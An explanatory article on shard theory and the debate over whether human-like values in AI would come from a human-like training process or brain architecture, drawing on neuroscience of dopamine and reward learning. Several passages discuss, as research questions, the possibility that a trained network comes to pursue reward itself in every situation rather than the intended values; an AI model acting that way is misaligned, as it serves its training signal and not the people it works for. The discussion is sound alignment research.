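# Whether human-like values come from a similar training process or a similar brain architecture

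## The claim: architecture, training process and human-like values

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act on what people want. One of its open questions is where human values come from, and how much of that source an AI system would need to value the same things. In this debate, a "value" is any lasting influence on decisions that favours some kind of outcome, so a craving for sweets counts as well as a commitment to honesty.

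The question matters in practice because developers can't train a system on every situation it will meet. How it behaves in new situations, called its generalization, depends on what it learned from the situations in its training. People generalize their values fairly well. A child who learns to be kind to classmates usually grows up able to be kind to colleagues, foreigners and dogs, without a separate lesson for each. An AI might need a brain-like architecture for its values to extend to new cases as a person's do, or a similar training process might be enough.

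The argument that human-like values result from a similar training process comes mostly from shard theory, a research programme begun by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner in 2022. In 2023 Pope told Daniel Filan, host of the alignment podcast AXRP, that the best way to align an AI is to have it form values through a process as close as possible to the one that forms them in people. Critics reply that the human process depends on innate machinery and training goals that artificial networks do not share.

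Pope defended his advice by comparing two ways of copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly than a copyist can, but a copyist who repaints the picture also reproduces the texture of the brushwork and the smell of the paint, which nobody thought to ask for. No one has fully listed the important features of human values either, so Pope would rather repeat the process that made them than match the features someone happened to measure. Filan objected that a camera gives finer control than a brush, and Pope granted that the analogy breaks down at that point. Another weakness is that the copyist has the same kind of hands and eyes as the first painter, as well as similar training. The comparison therefore favours repeating the process but leaves open how much of the painter's own makeup is part of that process.

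### Why a copied brain would not settle the matter

The most literal copy of a brain would be an emulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, define an emulation as a model that matches a system's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biological detail. They use "simulation" for a model that only has to match the outputs. Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary, which would imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly but, if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, would most likely make one up. A true emulation would find the stored memory or report that there was none.

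*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two proposals for building safe artificial general intelligence (AI about as broadly capable as a person) by imitating the brain. Eth proposes that emulating human brains is probably the best path, especially if the emulated people are unusually moral. Jilk and colleagues propose "neuromorphic" systems, which borrow the brain's design without copying any individual, so that developers could use existing knowledge of human drives to foresee dangers and plan the training. The review cautions that an emulated person would live in different surroundings with different abilities, and might not stay as moral as the original. It adds that a neuromorphic system could be even less safe, since it might lack the safeguards of an exact copy.

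Even if an emulation kept its original's values, that would not show whether the brain's layout or the person's upbringing had produced them. A scan of an adult brain captures both the general layout, which develops under genetic control, and the connection strengths, which decades of experience have adjusted. The copy should therefore have human values under either explanation. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change one factor and keep the other, for example by emulating a newborn's brain and raising it in a thoroughly unhuman way, or by giving a human upbringing to a network with a different layout.

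The diary model doesn't settle the question either, because it differs from its author in both respects: it lacks the brain's layout, and it learned from the diary instead of from the life behind it. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute its failure to the second difference, since a diary holds far too little information to determine the brain that wrote it. That explanation concerns what the model learned from, so a shard theorist could accept it without changing their view.

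The experiment is a long way off. According to the same report, no method can yet record the individual signals of nearly every neuron in any animal's brain. Researchers have complete wiring maps of a small worm and of the adult fruit fly. Simulations close to the human brain in size use much simplified neurons, and nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation would need. Evidence on the source of values therefore has to come from learners that already exist.

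### What can differ between two learners

At least five things can vary, although "brain or education" suggests only two. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a 2023 review of image-recognition networks as models of sight, lists three that designers specify: the objective, the learning rule and the architecture. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a 2026 paper that uses neural networks to model altered states of consciousness, adds the training data. The fifth is the order in which the data arrive, which can also matter.

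| What can differ | What it means | In a person | In a large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The fixed layout: the kinds of units, how they connect, how information can flow | The layout of the cortex and other brain regions | Stacked layers of artificial units |
| Learning rule | How experience changes the connection strengths | Changes at the junctions between neurons, by a rule still in dispute | Small adjustments that reduce a measured error |
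| Objective or reward function | What training pushes the learner to improve, and which events count as reward | Predicting the senses; largely innate rewards such as food and warmth | Predicting text; rewards that developers choose |
| Experience | What the learner meets | A body, a family, a society | Mostly text, often with images and sound |
| Order of experience | The sequence in which it meets them | Infancy first, then the rest | Whatever schedule the developer sets |

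A learning history is the sequence of a learner's experiences and the rewards or corrections that came with them. The training process consists of this history, the objective and the learning rule. The dispute is therefore over whether human-like values come from the first row of the table or from the other four.

*Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) proposed that the brain has many objectives, or "cost functions", which differ between regions and change as the brain develops. Adam Marblestone, who worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind and now runs the research organization Convergent Research, took the idea further in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He suggested that evolution may switch objectives on at different stages, giving each part of the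 brain its own curriculum. If he is right, the same event could teach a toddler one thing and a teenager another. Marblestone also listed the learner's initial connection strengths as a difference. In artificial networks these are usually random. The dispute about innate values is partly about how random they are in a newborn.

The argument uses four terms from the study of learning, which can all be explained with the example of an evening with a friend. A person tells a joke over dinner and the friend smiles. In reinforcement learning, whatever led to a reward becomes more likely to recur in similar situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, uses a similar example, in which the smile activates the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that came before the smile and makes the person inclined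 to see that friend again.

But many thoughts came before the smile, including the person's decision to call the friend, the choice of restaurant and the idea for the joke. Credit assignment determines which of these thoughts the reward strengthens, so it affects what kind of person results. The person becomes a little more likely to joke if the joke gets the credit, or a little more sociable if the decision to call does.

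Meanwhile, the diner's brain was also predicting the friend's next word or expression and correcting itself when it was wrong. This is self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its own input, without needing a reward. Language models get most of their knowledge this way, from text. Pope starts from this similarity when he argues that brains and networks are alike. He told Filan that in both, most of the thinking comes from prediction, and a modest amount of reinforcement learning steers it.

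The following week, the diner sits next to a stranger. The evening with the friend supports both "this friend likes jokes" and "people like jokes" equally well, but only the second lesson suggests that the stranger will like them too. An inductive bias is a learner's built-in tendency to prefer one such lesson over another when experience supports both. Two learners with the same history but different inductive biases can agree about everything they have met so far and disagree about the first new case. If architecture sets these biases, a human education might make a network behave like a human in familiar situations but differently in unfamiliar ones.

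### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the case for a similar education runs like this:

1. Human values form mainly through the reinforcement of habits of thought, each tied to the kind of situation in which it brought reward.
2. Artificial networks that learn by reinforcement form values in the same way.
3. If reward and experience stay the same, a change of architecture makes little difference to the values that result.
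4. Developers can give a network reward and experience close enough to a human's.

Such a network would therefore value much the same things as humans do, and extend those values to new cases in much the same way.

In shard theory, a shard is a set of decision influences built by similar past rewards. Pope thinks that reinforcement and prediction together account for most of human learning but not all of it, so the word "mainly" in the first premise matters. He told Filan that infants probably look at faces more than at other things, which affects what they later learn, and that the distances between brain regions and the noise in neurons' signals probably have an influence too. If a large share of human values came from sources like these, a network that reproduced only the reinforcement would miss that share.

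The second premise could fail even if the first were true. Pope holds that reward is "the chisel that shapes those values", and that a trained system does not usually come to want reward itself. A person rewarded by a friend's smile ends up caring about the friend. A network with enough reinforcement might instead come to pursue, in every situation, whatever scores highly in training, and nothing about people rules this out.

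Pope's third premise relies on the claim that a network's inductive bias is largely determined by the data it learns from. He described an experiment in which researchers trained a small network to tell whether points lay inside a circle. After training, most small changes to the network's connection strengths altered the radius of the circle it had learned, when they might have changed its answer for only a single point. The data had therefore shaped how the network would learn next. However, the experiment involved only one network and a toy problem. To support the third premise directly, an experiment would have to train different architectures on the same data and compare how they generalize.

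The third premise is in tension with the fourth. Pope conceded that the power of data "doesn't by itself guarantee convergence" between brains and networks, because the two learn from different data. Filan argued that if data determine the outcome, we should expect different data to produce different outcomes. So if architecture matters less, producing human-like values depends more on getting reward and experience right.

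Pope replied that even large differences in data sometimes matter surprisingly little. Blind people hold much the same moral values as sighted people, although they miss an enormous part of the usual input and evolution is unlikely to have prepared for their case. But blind people grow up among other humans and, as far as anyone knows, have the same kinds of innate reward as everyone else. Their case suggests that a learner can lose one channel of experience and still acquire human morality, but it doesn't show what happens to a learner with no body, no childhood and different rewards.

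### A weak reading and a strong one

The claim that AIs will form values "as humans do" can be read in two ways. On the weak reading, AIs will acquire values through the same kind of process as humans, in which past reward leaves them with many separate influences on their decisions, each most active in particular situations. On the strong reading, AIs will acquire the same values as humans. The first two premises are enough for the weak reading, but the strong reading needs all four.

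Pope accepts the weak reading but has said that it does not imply the strong one. He expects AIs to share the dynamics of human values, meaning how values form and interact, but says those values could be oriented "towards completely different things". For example, a system rewarded only for closing sales might develop attachments as stubborn and as dependent on circumstance as any human loyalty, but they would all be about closing sales.

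The weak reading is still useful. If it holds, researchers can study how rewards turn into values in people and use what they learn to choose rewards for machines. But it can't reassure anyone about a particular system. Even the strong reading is less reassuring than it seems, because a network could satisfy it with values anywhere within the human range, and some humans are cruel.

Filan asked Pope why shard theorists were not building artificial childhoods. Pope answered that the usual training of language models already resembled human learning closely, and that most of the remaining differences probably did not matter. He would also rather leave out some features of the brain. A person can adopt a new moral philosophy through private reasoning and show no outward sign of it, whereas the connection strengths in GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, changed only when its developers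 trained it. Pope therefore wants to reproduce only the parts of the human process that produce good values, which requires knowing which parts those are.

### Where innate reward belongs

The reward function is hard to classify as either architecture or training process, and this accounts for a good deal of the disagreement. In machine learning, developers write the reward function as part of the training set-up and can replace it without changing the network's layout. In an animal, the reward function consists of circuits that grow under the genome's direction and make sugar rewarding but not pain. One could reasonably call these circuits part of the brain's architecture, because they are wiring, or part of the training process, because they train the rest of the brain.

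In *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk, Marblestone adopts AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's division of the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts more or less blank and learns during an animal's lifetime. The steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies rewards and reflexes. Marblestone writes that squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other, although the learning subsystems of the two species have largely the same structure. He attributes the difference to what each steering subsystem rewards.

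The squirrel evidence could support either the training process or architecture. Patel's interview with Marblestone is headlined with the claim that the brain's secret is "its reward functions, not its architecture", which seems to support shard theory. A critic could conclude from the same evidence that human values depend on specialized innate wiring that no language model has. The two sides agree about the animals but disagree about whether the hypothalamus counts as part of the training process or the architecture.

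In the four premises, as in machine learning, reward is part of the training process. This makes the third premise fairly easy to believe, because it concerns only the layout of the part that learns. The fourth is much harder to believe, because developers would have to supply something close to human reward, which nobody has fully described. If the brain's reward circuits were counted as architecture instead, the difficulty would move to the third premise, which would have to hold even between learners with different innate rewards, but the amount of work would stay the same. A developer who doesn't need to copy the cortex may still have to find out what the hypothalamus rewards and when.

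## Shards: values as situation-bound habits built by reward

Human values extend beyond innate rewards such as sugar. Adults also care about family photographs, regional traditions and people they will never meet. "The shard theory of human values", an essay Pope and Turner published in September 2022, describes how a brain might develop such values from simple rewards. The first premise, that human values form mainly through the reinforcement of habits of thought, comes from this essay.

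### Three assumptions about the newborn brain

Pope and Turner assume that the cortex, the outer part of the brain that handles most perception and planning, is locally random at birth. Genes fix the large-scale plan, such as which regions connect, but the fine wiring inside each region starts out nearly random. On this view, a newborn has no circuit for recognizing or wanting juice.

They also assume that the cortex learns by self-supervised prediction. As it gets better at predicting what the baby will see, hear and feel next, it builds a world model, an internal picture of what is around the baby and what would happen if the baby took a particular action.

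Pope and Turner's remaining assumption is that the brain learns by reinforcement, with rewards from innate circuits that respond to simple events such as sugar on a hungry baby's tongue. They argue that these circuits have no access to the world model, since the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will come to represent juice. The circuits can therefore reward juice only through its taste.

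### The juice example

Pope and Turner illustrate the theory with a baby who comes to want juice. They offer the details as speculation about how one simple value could form.

At first the baby has a few reflexes, such as grasping and sucking, and otherwise moves its arms more or less at random. Eventually it brings a pouch of juice to its mouth, and the taste of sugar activates a reward circuit. Credit assignment then strengthens whatever was active in the cortex shortly before. Because the baby has learned so little, that activity amounts to something like "pouch in front of me, so reach". The next time a pouch appears, the baby is more likely to reach for it.

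Credit assignment at this age is probably crude, because simple innate circuits have to do it. In *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview of the research programme, David Udell suggests one rule that such circuits could manage: strengthen everything that was active in the last thirty seconds, except what was already active before that. The rule would also strengthen a kick that happened to come before the juice. But kicks don't reliably lead to juice, so Udell expects them to persist as minor tics at most, while reaching continues to be rewarded.

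Meanwhile, the baby is learning through prediction that things still exist when they are out of sight. One day the pouch is behind the baby, who happens to turn around, sees it and drinks. The reward makes the baby more likely to turn around when its world model represents juice behind it. Previously only the sight of a pouch could trigger the baby's behaviour, but now a belief about where the juice is can trigger it too.

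The world model also learns to predict the effects of the baby's own movements. A thought such as "this movement would bring the pouch into view, so make it" can now earn reward, and through many such thoughts the baby learns to make simple plans. By this time it has other shards, built by other rewards, perhaps for toys and for the company of adults. A baby that keeps turning back and forth between the juice and a friendly adult gets neither, so reward favours plans that the baby sticks to long enough to succeed.

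Pope and Turner use "bidding" for plans as a metaphor for how shards compete. When the juice shard is active, its circuits fire in ways that have made juice-getting plans more likely in the past, for example by bringing the memory of a pouch to mind at the right moment. The theory leaves open how the brain weighs these influences and combines them into one decision.

The juice shard consists of all the influences that trace back to the reward for juice. Pope and Turner call its small parts subshards, such as reaching for a visible pouch or turning around for a hidden one. They prefer "shard" to "value" partly because few people would list doughnuts among their values, although a person can have a doughnut shard.

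### Why the child wants juice and not the reward signal

Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a child whose juice shard was built by reward need not want reward itself or treat juice as a way of getting it. He calls a learner a "reward optimizer" if, among other things, it would reliably choose getting the reward for pizza without eating any over eating pizza without getting the reward. Like Pope, he thinks reinforcement does not usually produce such learners.

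When the baby's reward circuit fires, the thoughts active in the cortex are about the pouch, so credit assignment strengthens those thoughts. Credit assignment can only strengthen thoughts the baby is having, and the baby has no concept of a reward signal. By the time a person learns that brains contain reward circuits, they already have thousands of shards about other things.

Those shards determine how a person responds if a surgeon offers to implant a wire that would stimulate their reward circuits all day. The person imagines life with the wire and finds no friends, work or children in it. Shards for all of these weigh against the plan. Few weigh in favour, though some may, because the theory allows that people can value pleasant sensations as well as things in the world. Fear of brain surgery would also lead most people to refuse, so the refusal alone is weak evidence for the theory.

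Udell's example of heroin is more telling, because it involves no surgery and the drug is known to be intensely rewarding. He argues that people avoid heroin because they foresee that they would stop caring about other things. The first dose would strengthen the thoughts that led to it and build a heroin shard powerful enough to push aside their other values. The theory therefore predicts that people will mostly refuse before the first dose and crave the drug afterwards. The refusal would be harder to explain if people simply pursued as much reward as possible.

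However, the timing argument works best for one kind of learner. In 2023 Turner added a note that his essay was about "model-free policy gradient" methods, which strengthen whatever came before a reward and do not search for actions they predict will bring more. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (2023), a critical summary of the theory, gives an example of a method that does search, the game-playing program MuZero, which looks for moves it predicts will have high value. The pseudonymous writer Gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning methods, and this disagreement prompted the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*.

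If the brain also plans by predicting reward, the child might still want juice, because the child has learned to expect reward from juice. But an adult who understood the wire could work out that it would bring more reward than juice ever did, and the theory would also need to explain why this conclusion doesn't make most people want the wire.

The disagreement is part of a wider puzzle about what reward corresponds to in people. In a talk about it, de Font Reaulx describes two conflicting requirements. Reward should be simple enough to match the brain's innate signals, but it should also be something a person tries to achieve. Shard theorists drop the second requirement.

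### A worked example: helping a child

Pope and Turner use the theory to explain a familiar inconsistency. Most people would ruin an expensive suit to pull a drowning child out of a pond, but few give the same amount of money to save a child far away. They suggest that most of the rewards people have received for helping children, such as a child's smile, came when the child was in front of them. The thoughts that lead to helping are therefore most active when a child is in view.

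A learner with only two inputs is enough to show the effect. The input x₁ is 1 if the child's face is visible and 0 if it isn't. The input x₂ is 1 if the learner knows that the child needs help. Each input has a weight, w₁ or w₂, which measures how strongly it pushes towards helping. The learner helps with probability

p = sigmoid(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. It maps 0 to one half and large positive numbers to values close to 1. Each time the learner helps and receives a reward, the weight of every input that was 1 grows by 1 − p. Under this simple policy gradient rule, a reward changes the weights little if the learner was already almost certain to help.

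Both weights start at 0, so the learner helps half the time. Suppose it earns three rewards, each for helping a child whose face it can see and whose need it knows. The first reward adds 0.50 to each weight. This raises the probability of helping in that situation to sigmoid(1.00), or 0.73, so the second reward adds 0.27 and the third adds 0.18. Both weights end up at about 0.95. For a visible child they add up to 1.89, and the learner helps with probability 0.87. For a child it has heard about but can't see, only w₂ applies, and the probability is 0.72.

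Nothing in the calculation gives distant children a lower value. The learner helps them less because half of what its rewards strengthened was a response to a face. Part of the lesson carries over all the same, since 0.72 is well above the one half it started from. A few variations show what the gap depends on:

| Learner | Helps a visible child | Helps an unseen child |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reward | 0.50 | 0.50 |
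| After three face-to-face rewards | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| After a hundred face-to-face rewards | 0.995 | 0.93 |
| After three, with a competing motive of strength 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| After three, with a single input for "a child needs help" | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The competing motive might be a wish to save money, which subtracts 1.5 from the total whether or not the child is visible. The learner now helps most of the children it can see and fails to help most of those it can't, whereas before the two cases differed only in degree. This is roughly the pattern Pope and Turner set out to explain.

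The last row bears on the third premise, that architecture makes little difference if reward and experience stay the same. This learner got the same three rewards in the same situations, but its only input is on whenever a child needs help, seen or unseen, so it treats the two children alike. These inputs were chosen by hand, but a real brain or network has to form its own. If its architecture largely determines which inputs it forms, the same rewards could produce different values.

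Other explanations of the drowning child fit equally well so far. A person at the pond can see that nobody else is helping and that the rescue has worked, whereas a donor can see neither. People may also have an inborn response to a face in distress. The shard explanation differs from these in making the gap depend on a person's history. If the learner's fourth reward comes from helping an unseen child, only w₂ rises, to 1.23. The probability then rises from 0.72 to 0.77 for unseen children but only from 0.87 to 0.90 for visible ones, which narrows the gap. By the same reasoning, years of rewarding work on a telephone helpline should narrow the gap in a person.

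### Subagents, utility functions and habits

Psychologists and AI researchers call a part of a mind with its own goals and plans a subagent. Pope and Turner say that most shards are much simpler than that, and they compare the typical shard to a bacterium or a thermostat. The juice shard influences a planner that all the shards share, rather than making its own plans, and it does so only in ways that past rewards have strengthened.

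Udell thinks large shards become more like subagents as a person grows up. He describes a student who turns down a place at a prestigious law school, despite the money, because she dislikes her own egotism and expects life there to strengthen it. In his account, her other shards foresee that law school would keep rewarding the egotistical one, so they combine to prevent this while they still can.

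A utility function is a single ranking of all possible outcomes. A person who had one would make the same choice between the same outcomes in every situation, as an ideal decision-maker would, but real people often don't. Udell mentions drinkers who switch between carefully avoiding bars and drinking heavily. He suggests that the sight or thought of alcohol activates a shard that their other shards can hold in check only by keeping them away from it. He still considers shards and utility functions compatible. A ranking of all possible worlds would never fit in a brain, and he regards shards as the rough version that a limited mind can hold. If a person's shards negotiated perfectly, the person would behave much as if they had a utility function.

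Udell explains moral philosophy in a similar way. A person's shards together drive a search for a rule that satisfies each shard in the situations where it is active, much as a philosopher looks for a principle that fits all our intuitions. Many rules may fit, and the shards don't constrain what each rule implies in situations that none of them covers. So even an AI with exactly our shards could settle on a different rule and extend our values differently.

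Shards are most like habits, but an ordinary habit is a fixed response to a cue. A child with only a habit of reaching left would keep reaching left after somebody moved the juice, whereas a child with a juice shard can use its world model to find a way round the table to reach it.

Beren Millidge's *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* (2023) says that much of shard theory looks like a reinvention of behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by past rewards and punishments, without referring to thoughts. Turner replied that behaviourism is wrong and differs from shard theory in important ways. In shard theory, a reward's effect depends on the thought that came before it, so a compliment on an essay could make a writer keener on approval or more careful, depending on what the writer was thinking about.

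### Shards as parts of a network

Millidge's best guess was that a shard in an artificial network would be a subnetwork that produces one kind of rewarded behaviour and is only loosely coupled to other such subnetworks. Each subnetwork would be more active the more the situation resembled those in which its behaviour had earned reward. A final step would combine their outputs into a choice, so a strong push towards one action would make the others less likely. The weights in the helping example are about the simplest form such a subnetwork could take.

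This reading could be false, because a network could produce the same behaviour in other ways. It might use everything it has learned to work out what kind of situation it is in, then take the one action that fits. Any competition would then be between interpretations of the situation rather than between actions. Or the network might be one tightly coupled circuit in which every reward slightly changes everything. It could still favour juice in some situations and company in others, but researchers who examined its internals would find no separate part to call the juice shard. Millidge considered this an empirical question and found the evidence from trained networks mixed.

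He added that the theory assumes a learner trained mainly by model-free reinforcement on many different rewards. Nothing would cause shards to form in an AI that worked out the best plan for a fixed goal from scratch each time.

### Objections to the concept

Critics complain that nobody has defined a shard precisely. Pope and Turner define shards by reference to similar past rewards but don't specify how similar the rewards must be, so it is unclear whether a taste for lemonade belongs to the juice shard. There is also no established way to list the shards in a brain or a trained network. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* says the concept is close to a tautology when applied to artificial learners, because reinforcement by its nature strengthens what came before reward. The same summary defines shards as computations that were useful for getting reward, which excludes useless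 ones that reward strengthens by accident, such as the baby's kick. Shards therefore can't fully account for what a learner has picked up.

Turner agrees that the theory needs more precision, but replies that it can still yield predictions clear enough to check, such as where a trained network will go in a new maze. One proposed way to identify shards is to record how each reward changes a network's connection strengths and look for a small set of recurring changes that combine to produce all the others. Each recurring change would count as a shard, which follows the original definition quite closely. But the general problem remains unsolved. In 2026, MATS's *Team Shard*, the page for Turner's group in a research training programme, still listed "Formalizing shard theory" among its open projects.

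Other critics say the idea is old. Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986) described intelligence as the product of many simple parts. Predictive processing, a neuroscience theory, already treated the brain as a machine for predicting its own input, and CHAI names it as one of Pope and Turner's starting points. Kaj Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* had proposed that human values are mental representations that encode the brain's learned estimates of future reward.

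The closest comparison is hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a learner builds long sequences of behaviour out of shorter ones. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) based a framework for it on "options". The McGill University lecture notes *More on Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) define an option by the situations in which it can start, a rule for choosing actions while it runs, and the probability that it stops in each situation. For example, a robot might have an option to drive forward that can start whenever nothing is in its way. This definition is much more exact than anything shard theorists have offered. Options also differ somewhat from shards, because an option controls behaviour until it stops, whereas several shards can influence the same decision at once.

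Turner disagrees that shard theory just restates the common view of networks as bags of simple rules. He says that view leads people to expect a collection of shallow statistical tricks, while he wants to know how small parts interlock and gradually build up intelligence. Who had the idea first has little bearing on whether the first premise is true, but the new vocabulary does make the older research harder to find.

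A more serious complaint is that the theory doesn't explain in much detail how a reflex to grab a pouch develops into sophisticated shards that negotiate about law school. Turner has accepted that this gap is substantial. Udell makes the related point that the theory has no good account of how wiser understanding changes what a person values. People get better at learning from their mistakes as they age, and may come to regret a decision years later without any new punishment, but innate reward circuits have no access to that understanding.

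These gaps matter most for reflective adults, the people whose values developers would most like an AI to share. A contributor to *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a forum discussion from March 2026, thinks the theory describes animals better than adult humans. He finds it a fair account of how current language models make decisions, but expects it to stop fitting as systems become smarter and more reflective, perhaps because they will form a concept of reward and pursue that.

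Finally, a theory that explains values by past rewards might be able to explain anything after the fact. Pope and Turner answer with a hypothetical finding that people become timid when they stand among tall sunflowers. Shard theory could explain this only if timid thoughts near sunflowers had led to reward in the past. That has happened to hardly anyone, so the theory predicts that the effect doesn't exist. But it can explain Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary people obeyed a man in a lab coat who told them to give someone what they believed were painful electric shocks, because most people have spent years being rewarded for deferring to figures like him.

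This answer works because everyone knows roughly what experiences people have with sunflowers. In a less familiar case, a shard theorist can imagine whatever history would produce the value. If one man did turn timid among sunflowers, someone could suggest that as a boy he had escaped a beating in a sunflower field by keeping quiet. Shard theorists accept that the right history could produce many different values, and say that the theory is easiest to refute through its assumptions, for example by showing that the brain does not learn by reinforcement. Explanations of particular values can be tested only with a record of the rewards, which researchers almost never have for a person but can keep in full for an artificial network.

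## Reinforcement in the brain: whether people learn their values this way

For decades neuroscientists have investigated whether the brain learns by reinforcement, mostly by studying neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that can change how strongly other neurons connect. The evidence is good for mice and rats learning about water and sugar, but much weaker for the values people argue about, which the first premise also has to cover.

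### Reward prediction error

On the leading theory, dopamine neurons signal surprise about reward. An animal expects a certain amount of reward in each situation, and when events turn out better or worse than that, the difference corrects the expectation. Researchers call this difference the reward prediction error and write it as

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here s is the situation the animal was in, s′ is the one it has just entered, and r is the reward it received on the way. V is the reward it expects to follow from a situation. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each step the animal adds a fraction of δ to V(s).

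Suppose the juice in the baby's pouch is worth 1, γ is 0.9, and the baby corrects its expectations by half of each error. At first the pouch means nothing to the baby, so V(pouch) is 0. When the baby drinks, δ = 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, and V(pouch) rises to 0.5. The next pouch appears while the baby is playing and expecting nothing, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. This time the pleasant surprise begins before the baby tastes anything, and the taste produces an error of only 0.5.

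| Encounter with a pouch | V(pouch) beforehand | Error when the pouch appears | Error when the baby drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| After many | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

If a pouch then turns out to be empty, the error is −1 and the baby expects less from the next one.

On this theory, a fully expected reward produces no learning, so a value stops growing once the learner gets what it expects. But the sight of the pouch now produces a prediction error, which can reinforce whatever the baby did to bring it into view. A long chain of such steps could connect sugar to things with no taste. Shard theorists need something like this to explain an adult's attachment to family photographs in terms of simple innate rewards.

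### What dopamine neurons signal

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) trained mice with a smell that was followed by water three times out of four. At first the mice's dopamine neurons responded strongly to the water and weakly to the smell. Over five sessions the response to the water shrank and the response to the smell grew, much as in the table.

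Experiments that stimulate or inhibit dopamine neurons can show that dopamine causes the learning, which recordings alone can't. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* summarizes evidence that stimulating these neurons just after an action can make an animal repeat it, and that inhibiting them can stop natural rewards from reinforcing behavior.

The main challenge comes from a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed that when something important happens, such as a reward, animals look back to work out which events have come before it more often than chance would predict, and so infer its cause. They ran eleven tests on which the two theories disagree, and concluded that the results fitted theirs. In one test, mice new to the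 laboratory received drops of sugar water at unpredictable times. If dopamine signals surprise, the response should have been largest at the start and then shrunk a little, but in every mouse it grew. In another, the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons while mice waited for a reward. The standard theory implied that the mice would learn nothing, but all of them learned.

Qian and colleagues replied with an experiment in which a backward-looking account predicts the wrong result. Once their mice had learned that a smell meant water, some of them also received water at other times, without warning. These mice began to lick less at the smell, and their dopamine response to it fell. Another group got the same amount of extra water, but it followed a new smell. These mice licked at the original smell as much as before, and their dopamine response to it fell less. In both groups half of all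 the water followed the original smell, so a purely backward-looking learner should have responded to it in the same way. Prediction error can explain the difference. Water that comes without warning makes waiting more valuable, which raises V(s), so the smell is less of an improvement when it arrives.

The explanation works only if the model represents the waiting time in a suitable way. Jeong and colleagues had objected that theorists can choose these representations freely, which makes the standard theory very hard to refute. Qian and colleagues partly answered this objection by training artificial networks with the same learning rule. The networks developed a similar representation without anyone designing it.

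*Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports on a preprint from the Harvard laboratory behind Qian's experiment. The team stimulated neurons that feed into the dopamine system and saw a burst of dopamine activity followed by a dip, which amounts to subtracting the recent past from the present. This happened even in untrained mice, so the subtraction seems to be built in. Vijay Namboodiri, the head of the San Francisco laboratory, said the result did not completely rule out his model.

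His own group has since found that mice need fewer trials to learn when the trials are further apart, which the standard theory did not predict. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught mice that a tone meant sugar water. Mice that waited a minute between trials needed about 94 trials to learn this, while mice that waited ten minutes needed about nine. Both groups took about the same total time, so nine tenths of the first group's trials had apparently added nothing.

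In all these accounts reward starts the learning, which is the claim shard theory most depends on. They differ over what the animal learns. If reward strengthens whatever came before it, the baby's accidental kick gets some credit along with the reach. If reward prompts a search for causes, the kick gets little credit, and the baby learns that pouches lead to juice. That knowledge belongs to the baby's world model, and some other process must turn it into a desire. A brain that learns this way looks more like a planner that predicts reward, and Turner's argument that learners don't pursue reward is weakest for such planners. If Burke's result holds for human values, one rare reward could shape a person as much as ten common ones, and a developer could not reproduce a childhood by matching the number of rewards.

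Dopamine also seems to help animals learn things that have nothing to do with reward. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as rewards. In three experiments reported in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers activated dopamine neurons while rats learned which events followed which. The rats learned the sequences, but the cues did not become valuable to them. So a burst of dopamine does not by itself show that an animal is forming a value. It may be improving the animal's picture of the world, which Pope and Turner attribute to prediction.

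### Habits that outlive their reward

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a dopamine signal that doesn't depend on reward. Their mice heard a burst of tones and earned water by going left or right, depending on whether the tones were mostly high or low. When the mice moved, dopamine rose in the tail of the striatum, part of a deep brain region that helps select actions. The rise got smaller as each movement became more predictable from the sound, and larger again when an unfamiliar noise replaced the tones. Unexpectedly big or small rewards did not change it.

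The researchers call this an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal did and what could have been predicted. When they produced the signal artificially as mice chose a side, the mice became more likely to make the same choice after the same sound. But the mice did not come to prefer a place where they received the stimulation, so it apparently wasn't pleasant.

A system that only repeats its past actions can't discover which actions are worth doing. In the researchers' computer model, a learner with this signal alone kept choosing at random, a learner with reward prediction error alone mastered the task, and a learner with both mastered it faster. The results in mice fitted the model. Switching off the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but it increasingly disrupted choices once a mouse was getting about two thirds of them right. In the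 corresponding part of the primate brain, such associations can last more than 100 days without reward.

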